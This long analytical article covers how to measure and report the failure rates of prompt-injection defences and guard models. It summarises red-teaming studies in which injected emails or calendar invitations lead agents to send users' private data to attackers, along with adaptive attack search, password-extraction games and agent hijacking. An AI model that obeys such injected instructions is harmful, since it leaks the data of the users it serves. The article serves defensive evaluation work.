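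Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat describes results from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which tested prompt injection against an agent operating a graphical interface. Without additional safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 24 attempts, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. The same model had no failures in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, a difference between applications that a single rate for the model would not have shown.

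Later Claude models have much lower rates on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports.

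An attack success rate measured over 15 attempts does not determine the rate for a single attempt. If all the attacks were equally likely to succeed, 2.0% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt. If 2.0% of the attacks always worked and the rest never did, the rate for a single attempt would also be 2.0%. Readers need success rates after different numbers of attempts to tell these cases apart.

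### Attackers who search

Attackers look for an input that works and keep using it, rather than picking inputs at random from a list, so the defence's weakest point matters more to them than its average performance.

Suppose one attack in 10,000 always gets through a defence and the others never do, so the average failure rate is 0.01%. A tester who tries 520 attacks at random has a 5% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance, and can then reuse that attack and succeed every time. Real attackers can do better than random guessing, because they can use each reply to choose the next attempt.

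*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for Google's models. In the tests, an AI agent reads an email or calendar invitation that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Three automated methods wrote the attacks and improved them using the model's responses. The researchers measured the success rate on conversations that the methods had not used.

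Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. The researchers first tested it on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then used the three methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best attack from each method had these results.

| Where the attack was placed | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
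|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | C | 98.6% | 0% |

The 18% and the 94.6% are not directly comparable, because the fixed set covered other tools and more types of data, and the table shows only the best attacks. But on the fixed set, training appeared to remove about four fifths of the risk, while method A was almost as successful as before on the calendar task. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

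Adaptive tests have the same weakness in a milder form, since a tester who used only method C on the calendar task would have seen no successes. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against all three methods. Attacks tailored to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences make the model's responses less useful as feedback without making the model much safer. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence unless the tester also tries attacks developed elsewhere.

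*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied human attackers through an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. The researchers collected 279,675 prompts in 36,239 sessions, about eight per session. Because players learn from each reply, the researchers record for each session whether the player ever succeeds. They argue that fixed benchmarks give overly optimistic results because providers already block many of the attacks in them.

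The hardest level combined three defences, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who attempted it succeeded, depending on the application. These players had all beaten each defence separately, so they were more skilled than average. The models date from 2024 and the players had only a game to win, so these rates don't apply to a current product.

Inputs can also vary when no attacker is searching for a failure. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A clean result for one wording may therefore not hold when a real user words the same request differently.

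### Changes in serving conditions

A test usually runs on one serving stack over a few hours, but production may run for months and the stack may change several times. If 10% of production traffic goes to a configuration that the tester never tried, the worst-case calculation raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to about 10.5%.

Most configurations will not be nearly that bad. Load changes how requests are batched, but the evidence so far is that batching changes only a small share of refusals and does not consistently make responses less safe. Hardware can have a larger effect on the generated text, as Cooper and colleagues found when they compared types of GPU. Finding out how much of that effect carries over to a particular defence requires testing it on both types.

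Unlike batching, quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, can shift the model's average performance. In the experiment by Kübler and colleagues, numerical noise left accuracy almost unchanged, but an 8-bit cache lowered it. A provider can therefore change a model's average performance without changing its name or training. The experiment used ordinary benchmark questions, so it doesn't show whether quantisation would make a defence stricter or weaker.

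Changing the settings can also change the failure rate, and not always in the expected direction. Broadwater found that the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. Most of GPT-OSS 20B's failures at temperature 0 were incoherent replies. A tester who chose temperature 0 as the cautious setting would have overestimated this model's failure rate at 0.8.

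After a model update, a clean test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one, even if the new one does better on every other benchmark. Shi and colleagues have run their attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models became far more capable, but their resistance to prompt injection did not improve to match. Some newer versions were easier to attack, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

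### Tasks with many decisions

An AI agent may read dozens of web pages and emails in one task, and a guard model may check each of them. If a defence has an independent 0.1% chance of failing on each attack, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks gets through is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 4.9% for a task with 50 attacks and 18% for one with 200.

Few tasks contain that many attacks, so *n* should be the number of decisions that involve an attack, not the number of steps. These decisions are also often correlated. If a malicious email stays in the agent's context, the model reads the same text at every step, and a defence that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

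Longer tasks can also give a defence more chances to stop an attack. Suppose an attacker needs the agent to open a file, copy its contents and send them to an outside address, and a guard checks each action. The attack succeeds only if all three checks fail. Three independent checks that each fail 1% of the time would all fail once in a million attacks, but if they tend to miss the same attacks, the combined rate could be close to 1%.

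Converting a failure rate per decision into a rate per task requires knowing how the decisions depend on each other. Shi and colleagues tested attacks that needed only one additional action from the agent, and warn that some of the defences probably work less well against more complex attacks. Broadwater's calculation leaves out agent memory and correlated failures.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

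A larger production volume is easier to deal with than a change in the inputs, because it may be possible to extrapolate from the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for this. It estimates the probability that a query produces a harmful reply, instead of recording only whether a reply was harmful. The estimates are useful even when no harmful reply occurs in the test, because a query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is a worse sign than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

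The method converts each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. It then assumes that among the riskiest queries, the share *S* with a score above *ψ* follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries, they find the score at which *S* equals 1 in 100,000 and convert that score back into a probability.

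The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in a set of 100 has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>6</sup>, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

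Jones and colleagues tested this with up to 100,000 generated queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings.

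The method assumes that test and production queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how it can fail when the test lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion production prompts would contain about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can predict these failures.

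They also tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat collection, measuring the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example that they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the average squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, but those used a password game and a simple grid world.

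Other methods make rare failures easier to observe. Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one. With 500 samples per query, they could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model can't use it.

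Developers can also replay realistic traffic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is but lose precision when it is very rare. Developers can instead search for failures, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice and miss ones that will occur.

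### When production is safer than the test

Developers often test a model without the protections it has in production. Shi and colleagues tested the core Gemini models, while Google's products add further guardrails. Anthropic likewise tested the agentic safety of Claude Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Such tests help developers improve a model, but they can greatly overstate the failure rate of the complete product.

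Additional safeguards can make attacks much less successful, but their benefit varies and has to be measured for each system. When Shi and colleagues added a simple warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt, the success rate of the strongest attack on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. For Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards only lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and never with them, across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent draws from a wider population, the upper bound on the success rate with safeguards would still be about 2.3%.

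Production systems can also respond to an attacker's earlier attempts. Pfister and colleagues simulated a defence that ends a session after flagging three messages. Combined with the strongest set of defences, this stopped 75% of the attacks that those defences had missed when judging each message separately. A test that sends every attack in a new session would not measure this protection. It would also miss the effect of request limits and account bans, although an attacker with many accounts could avoid some of these.

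Most production traffic is much less hostile than a test set. A defence that fails on 5% of a specialist's best attacks may fail on a much smaller share of the crude attempts that ordinary users make. A tester could estimate the overall failure rate by weighting the rate for each kind of attack by its share of real traffic, but that average would not apply to a skilled attacker who uses only the best attacks.

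## Would deterministic inference solve the measurement problem?

The logits vary because the order of summation varies, so an operator can stop the variation by using the same order for every request. That change stopped the flips in Kadadekar's prompts and made the 1,000 completions about Richard Feynman identical. A fixed order makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't show how many attacks get past the defence.

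### Fixing the order of every sum

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations with long sums. In its simplest version of RMSNorm, one core always adds up the whole list for a token, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiles a single kernel configuration and uses it for every batch size. It reports that this is about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on matrices from Llama 3.1 8B, where the lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and the standard one at 527 trillion.

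Attention is harder because the kernel has to split the sum on long texts, or the GPU would be mostly idle. The lab therefore fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts. A text with 1,000 stored tokens always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. The server also writes new tokens into the KV cache before the attention kernel runs, so that old and new tokens go through the same blocks.

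To measure how much determinism slows inference, the lab requested 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds.

vLLM and SGLang now include modes based on this approach. All requests in a batch share the same kernels, so a single request that needs determinism slows down the rest. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic output, the total fell to about 415. In larger tests where every request ran in deterministic mode, SGLang lost between 24% and 36% of its throughput.

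Newer work suggests that much of this slowdown is avoidable. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant if their settings stay the same. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects the server's choice of kernels and settings, and fixes them in advance for the expected traffic. On two models, each running on four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary inference, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The guarantee holds only while those values stay fixed, so retuning them for new traffic may change the outputs.

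### Verifying the tokens or fixing the batch size

LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed and then corrects it. The server first generates several tokens with ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is running. It then runs those tokens through the same model again in a fixed-size window, so that the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If the two passes differ, LLM-42 keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next token from the second pass and regenerates the rest. It also replaces the stored KV values with those from the second pass, because rounding differences left in the cache could change later tokens. Users see only tokens that have passed this check.

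For example, the fast pass might generate "I can help with that" where the second pass generates "cannot" after "I". LLM-42 would keep "I", replace "can" with "cannot" and continue from there. The second pass is more repeatable than the first but no safer, so LLM-42 could equally replace "cannot" with "can".

Operators can request determinism for individual requests. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, slightly fewer than the 931 without determinism. Longer windows make checking more efficient but waste more work when a token differs. The server regenerated about 7% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

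Gond and colleagues name safety audits as one use for LLM-42, but audits are demanding because every request needs determinism. They found that LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight such workloads and 6% slower in the other. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), however, found in *CORUN* that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant inference when every request needed determinism.

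The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Gond and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and regenerated at most 11% of tokens in these workloads. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 rejected 18% of tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on Qwen3-32B and 45% on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that small errors in the router sometimes send a token to different experts, which would make the two passes disagree more often.

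CoRun, their own system, keeps most of the standard kernels and controls the batch size. Most of these kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in a batch with a fixed number of places (256 in their tests), filling empty places with dummy tokens. During generation, it also stops the attention kernel from splitting its sums, and it combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order.

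On three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. One step of generation for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary inference, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. The dummy tokens add substantial overhead when traffic is light. With one active request and more than 64 places in the batch, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode. It is therefore better suited to a tester who sends thousands of prompts at once than to a guard model with uneven traffic. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a similar method that also uses standard kernels but doesn't guarantee equal results for different batch sizes.

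### Do the deterministic modes work?

Qin and colleagues give a precise definition for checking these modes. An inference system is deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always get bit-identical logits at every position they both reach. The sampler state determines the random numbers used to pick tokens, so the definition covers any temperature. The definition also requires the logits to stay the same when the server splits a prompt differently or reuses a cached beginning, whereas batch invariance in the narrow sense only requires them to stay the same when the other requests in the batch change.

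Qin and colleagues repeated their bit-by-bit comparisons with the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, testing each with two attention programs, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched whenever only the batch or the chunking changed. But its logits for a text read in one go matched those for the same text written token by token in only 3 of 384 comparisons. It also failed one of the 14 comparisons with a cached beginning.

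On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category. The table gives the number of comparisons that matched exactly.

| What differed between the runs | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 193 of 296 | 242 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
| Chunking of the prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
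| Reading a text in one go, or writing it token by token | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 384 |
| Reuse of a cached beginning | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to layers in which Gemma attends only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to apply the window, and the result also changes how it divides the sums. A long text from one user can therefore change the arithmetic for another user's short text, even in a mode that is supposed to prevent this.

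Their own engine, Vosti, fixes its kernels in advance and has a machine-checked proof of determinism that relies on some assumptions about the compiler and GPU. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It currently runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

Qin and colleagues compared only logits, and most logit mismatches change neither the token nor the decision. With SGLang's ordinary settings, the logits differed in nearly half of their Llama comparisons when the batch changed. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but they show that changed answers can be much rarer than changed logits.

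A tester might therefore run a guard model based on Gemma in one of these modes and never see a verdict change. But that result would cover only the inputs and conditions tested, and the next input could produce a near-tie. Identical logits across runs guarantee that the model's decision on any given input stays the same, so testers don't have to look for near-ties.

### Can customers of commercial services get this guarantee?

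As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud still do not guarantee identical outputs in their general documentation. Cohere promises them at temperature 0, but a tester would need to check whether this holds when the load changes. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels to train its V4 model, but that is not a promise of identical outputs to customers of its commercial service.

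Gond and colleagues suggest that the performance overhead may be why operators have mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can turn on the deterministic modes in vLLM or SGLang. For a closed model, a tester needs the provider to run the test on a deterministic stack or to offer a specific guarantee.

### What a tester gains

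Determinism makes incidents much easier to investigate. If an attack gets through, an operator who has saved the complete input, the sampler state and the configuration can rerun the request and see the same failure. On an ordinary server, the defence might block the attack in the rerun, and the operator wouldn't know whether a colleague had fixed the problem or a near-tie had gone the other way. To replay an AI agent's run, the operator also needs to save the web pages, emails and tool results the agent read, because a deterministic model still responds differently to different text.

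Deterministic inference also helps isolate regressions, which are failures introduced by a change to the system. Suppose a developer edits a guard model's instructions and 12 of 1,000 verdicts change. On a deterministic stack, the edit caused all 12. On a server where 1% of verdicts change between runs, the developer would expect about ten changes without any edit. But determinism doesn't show whether the new instructions are better. If seven of the changes are new blocks and five are new failures, chance could easily produce that split between two equally good versions.

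Deterministic inference also makes repeated runs on a fixed stack unnecessary, because the within-prompt variance is zero. The tester can spend the money on new prompts instead. If the same input gets two different labels, the difference comes from the scorer, provided that the rest of the application is deterministic.

### What determinism leaves unknown

Deterministic inference would leave the share of attacks that get through as uncertain as before. A defence might always block 900 of 1,000 attack messages and always miss 50. The other 50 are near-ties that get through half the time, depending on the load. If the operator switches to a deterministic stack, each near-tie has an equal chance of always getting through or always being blocked.

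| | Ordinary server | Deterministic server |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate for one attempt | 7.5% | about 7.5% |
| Messages that get through at least once in ten independent attempts | 10% | about 7.5% |
| Messages that get through every time | 5% | about 7.5% |

The average failure rate stays about the same, because roughly 25 of the near-ties now always get through and the other 25 never do. A tester who samples from these messages still needs as many of them to estimate that rate. If a test of 520 independent attacks has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.57%.

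Resending a blocked message no longer helps an attacker, but the number of messages that work every time has risen by half, to 75. An attacker who finds one can reuse it until the operator changes the model or the stack. About 25 of the 75 were near-ties on the ordinary server, where the defence would have blocked half of the attempts to use them, and those blocks might have alerted the operator.

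Attackers can also edit a message instead of resending it. An extra space or a synonym changes the input and so shifts the logits slightly, which may reverse a near-tie. If each edit worked like an independent attempt, ten edited versions of a near-tie would be about as likely to succeed as ten retries on the ordinary server. The lower figure in the second row of the table would then reflect little real protection.

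Zhao and colleagues also exclude from the guarantee any change in hardware, kernel version, numerical format or the number of GPUs that share the model. Any of these changes can turn a message that the defence always blocked into one that always gets through. A million runs on one deterministic stack therefore test only one set of serving conditions, whereas runs on an ordinary server under varying load would at least have covered several orders of summation. If production uses two types of GPU, the tester has to run the prompts on both.

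A deterministic system can also be consistently wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that satisfies their definition by returning zero for every logit and always picking the same token. Similarly, a guard model that labels every message as safe would pass any test of determinism but wouldn't stop any attacks.

### Does deterministic testing hide risk?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic testing makes models look safer than they are. If a model's greedy reply is harmless, the test records no risk, even if sampling would sometimes produce a harmful reply.

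The table compares the share of attack prompts that succeed under greedy decoding with the share that succeed in at least one of eight samples, for four of the paper's seven models. The last column gives the part of the eight-sample rate that the greedy test misses.

| Model | Greedy decoding | At least one of eight samples | Difference (percentage points) | Share missed by the greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
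| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 25 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6% | 32% | 26 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 | 89% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more of the risk is hidden in more capable models. But the difference between the two rates is almost the same for the last three models. The missed share rises mainly because the greedy rate falls, and it would rise even if the hidden risk stayed constant. The comparison is also between one attempt and eight, so it doesn't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of retrying.

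It is also unclear to what extent these figures were measured rather than simulated. The paper describes tests with real attack prompts, but this table's caption refers to "our simulations". Angell and colleagues sampled each request 10,000 times, and their measurements are better evidence for the general point.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that a single greedy answer hides how sensitive a model is to wording. On four text-classification tasks, a Claude model using greedy decoding kept 79% to 82% of its original accuracy when the inputs were reworded. With a majority vote over ten samples, it kept 85% to 91%. The vote uses ten answers instead of one, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. If the figures are actual measurements, the greedy result suggests that a repeatable answer to one wording is a poor guide to the answer for another.

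The main reply to *Stochastic CHAOS* is that deterministic inference doesn't require greedy decoding. SGLang, for example, can compute noise from a seed, add it to the logits, and pick the token with the largest total. This has the same effect as ordinary random sampling, but the same seed always gives the same noise. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun with a fixed seed at a temperature of 0.6. For each of three models, 32 prompts gave the same tokens when run alone and in a batch of 32, although the outputs were at most eight tokens long. Xin and colleagues also reproduced sampled outputs bit for bit in different batches, with models as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

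A tester can therefore run each prompt with 1,000 different seeds to look for rare harmful replies, and later replay any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend fixed seeds and a fixed number of samples, and they consider exact reproducibility essential for regression testing and forensic analysis. But they oppose making determinism the default and judging a model's safety from one greedy reply per prompt.

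That objection is strong for a chatbot that samples its replies in production, because a greedy test measures a setting that users never get. It is weaker for a guard model that runs greedily in production, because a test with sampling can record failures that would never occur there. Sampling can still help to show where such a guard is fragile, since a message that receives both labels almost equally often is close to a tie, and a small edit or a new kernel could change its greedy label.

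## How should a test of a model-based defence be designed and reported?

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends replies. A guard model running at temperature 0 first labels each email "safe" or "unsafe", and the assistant receives only the emails labelled "safe". The security team wants to show that the guard misses fewer than 1% of emails with injected instructions. The company and its results are invented, but the calculations would apply to a real test.

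Official guidance covers only parts of a test of a model-based defence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It concentrates on tests of a model's capabilities and excludes tests of safeguards, although much of its advice applies to both. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, introduced in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* deals with safeguards directly but sets out a process and leaves the statistics to the tester.

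### Stating the claim

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. The claim "fewer than 1% of injected instructions" is too vague to test, because nobody can draw a random sample of all possible injections. The team therefore limits the claim to English emails that tell the assistant to send customer data to an outside address. The people writing the emails have read a short brief but can't test their emails on the guard.

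In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call a definition like this a probabilistic threat model. It specifies what counts as a success, how often each attack goal occurs, and the conditions the attacker works under. In the team's test, an attack succeeds if the guard labels the email "safe". The brief sets the mix of goals, and the attacker gets one attempt per email and no access to the guard. The attack success rate then estimates the chance that an attack drawn from this population succeeds.

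The team pays 628 freelancers to write one email each, so that the attacks are not all variations on a few ideas.

Before the test, two employees check that every email fits the definition. Anyone who already knew which emails the guard had missed might be tempted to reject those as unrealistic. Chouldechova and colleagues show why the check is necessary. They examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

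### Fixing the stack, the runs and the scorer

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch setting and kernels used in production, so the team sends its emails through the live service. It records the guard's version and prompt template, the numerical format, the inference software and its settings, and the GPU types. A team that buys its guard as a hosted service should also record the provider, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The Network also warns that a wrong chat template can degrade a model without any obvious sign. A small trial on separate emails can catch such mistakes before the real test.

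The team runs each email five times, for 3,140 runs in total. Only the first run counts towards the 1% claim, because sending an email again does not create a new attack. The other four show whether the verdict changes. The team assigns every run to a random hour of one week, so the test covers busy and quiet periods and both types of GPU in production. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one kind of attack is tested mostly when the servers are quiet.

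A program reads the guard's label, so nobody has to interpret the output to score it. The team also decides in advance how to count errors. If the guard times out, this company's service holds the email for a person to read, so the team counts a timeout as a block.

A guard that labelled everything "unsafe" would pass this test, so the team also sends 1,000 ordinary emails. Finally, it tries the attacks on an old guard known to be weak. If the old guard also stopped nearly all of them, a good result for the new one would mean little. Kaur notes that developers often build reference models for this kind of check but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against those models.

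### Setting the sample size and the stopping rule

If the team allows no misses, it needs 299 independent attacks for a 95% upper bound below 1%. To allow up to *k* misses, it needs the smallest *n* for which a guard with a 1% miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.01^{\,i}\;0.99^{\,n-i}\;\le\;0.05$$

The table gives the solutions, along with the chance that guards of different quality would pass.

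| Misses allowed | Attacks needed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 59% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 71% | 39% | 5% |

All three tests are equally strict with a guard that misses 1% of attacks, but a good guard is more likely to pass the longer ones. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.1% would fail the shortest test about one time in four, so the team chooses 628 attacks and allows two misses. At $20 an email, the attacks cost $12,560, compared with $5,980 for the shortest test, while all 3,140 runs cost $157 at 5 cents each. Failing the test wouldn't prove that the guard misses more than 1% of attacks, since a guard with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail it 61% of the time.

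The team has to choose one row before it starts. Suppose it instead ran 299 attacks, continued to 473 if there was a miss, and continued to 628 if there were too many misses for the second row. A guard with a 1% miss rate would then have three chances to pass and would pass 9.3% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%.

A team that wants the option of finishing early can plan two checks and allow a 2.5% error at each. It stops after 368 attacks if there are no misses, and otherwise continues to 720 and allows two misses in total. The total risk of passing a guard with a 1% miss rate then stays below 5%. Under any of these plans, the team can stop at the third miss, because the guard can no longer pass.

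Preregistration means writing down such decisions before collecting data. The International Network considers it best practice. Kaur recommends that developers preregister the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria.

### Why rerunning a failed test misleads

Suppose a less careful team tests its guard with 100 attacks, sees a miss and starts again with 100 new ones. If the guard's true miss rate is 1%, one such test has no misses with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. The chance that at least one of three tests has no misses is

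$$1-(1-0.37)^3 \approx 75\%$$

A reader who sees only the clean test can't tell that it was the third attempt. Longer tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. A guard with a 1% miss rate has a 5% chance of passing the 299-attack test on one attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three.

Because results can vary between runs, testers may also be tempted to rerun only the attacks that got through. Suppose an email gets past the guard 60% of the time, depending on the server's load. If a tester sends it twice more under independent conditions, there is a 64% chance that the guard blocks it at least once. A tester who then dismisses the original miss as a glitch and records the block has left a real failure out of the results.

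If the team changes the guard after a failed test, it can reasonably test again, but it should use new emails. The old ones may have influenced the change, so they would show how well the team fixed known problems rather than how well the guard handles unseen attacks. The International Network describes reporting results on the data used for tuning as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's capabilities. The new report should also mention the failed test.

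### A weak report and a sound one

A weak report of the email test might read as follows:

> The company tested its guard model at temperature 0 against hundreds of prompt-injection attacks. The guard blocked all attacks.

A sound report of the same test would be longer:

> From 5 to 11 October 2026, the team tested whether the guard misses fewer than 1% of English emails that tell the assistant to send customer data to an outside address. Each of 628 freelancers wrote one email without access to the guard. In the first run, the guard missed 1 of the 628 (0.16%), with an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75%. The team had decided beforehand to use 628 attacks and allow two misses, and this was its only test of this version. The team ran each email five times at random hours. Three emails got through at least once (0.48%, upper bound 1.23%), and none got through every time. The guard missed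 five times in all 3,140 runs. Four of the repeat runs timed out, and the service held those emails, so they count as blocks. Version 3.2 of the guard ran in bfloat16 on the live vLLM servers, which use two types of GPU, with prefix caching on and batch-invariant kernels off. A program read the guard's labels. The guard also blocked 12 of 1,000 ordinary emails. An older, weaker guard missed 57 of the 628 attacks. The 1% claim does not cover other languages, attachments or attackers who can test their emails on the guard. In a separate exercise, five specialists each had two days to test emails on the guard, and two of them found one that got through. The team will repeat the test after any change to the model or the serving stack.

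The guard missed only one email in its first run and blocked it in the second, so a team that reran just that email could have claimed that the guard blocked every attack.

In the sound report, the upper bound is below 1% for a single attempt but 1.23% for five attempts. The test therefore doesn't support the 1% claim against an attacker who sends the same email five times.

The specialists' results need a separate figure because each two-day exercise counts as one trial. Two successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, but they prove that a determined attacker can get past the defence. In NIST's agent-hijacking experiments, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on the others, where the best one succeeded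 81% of the time. NIST also recommends reporting each malicious task separately, since sending a harmless email to a stranger does far less damage than stealing a user's files.

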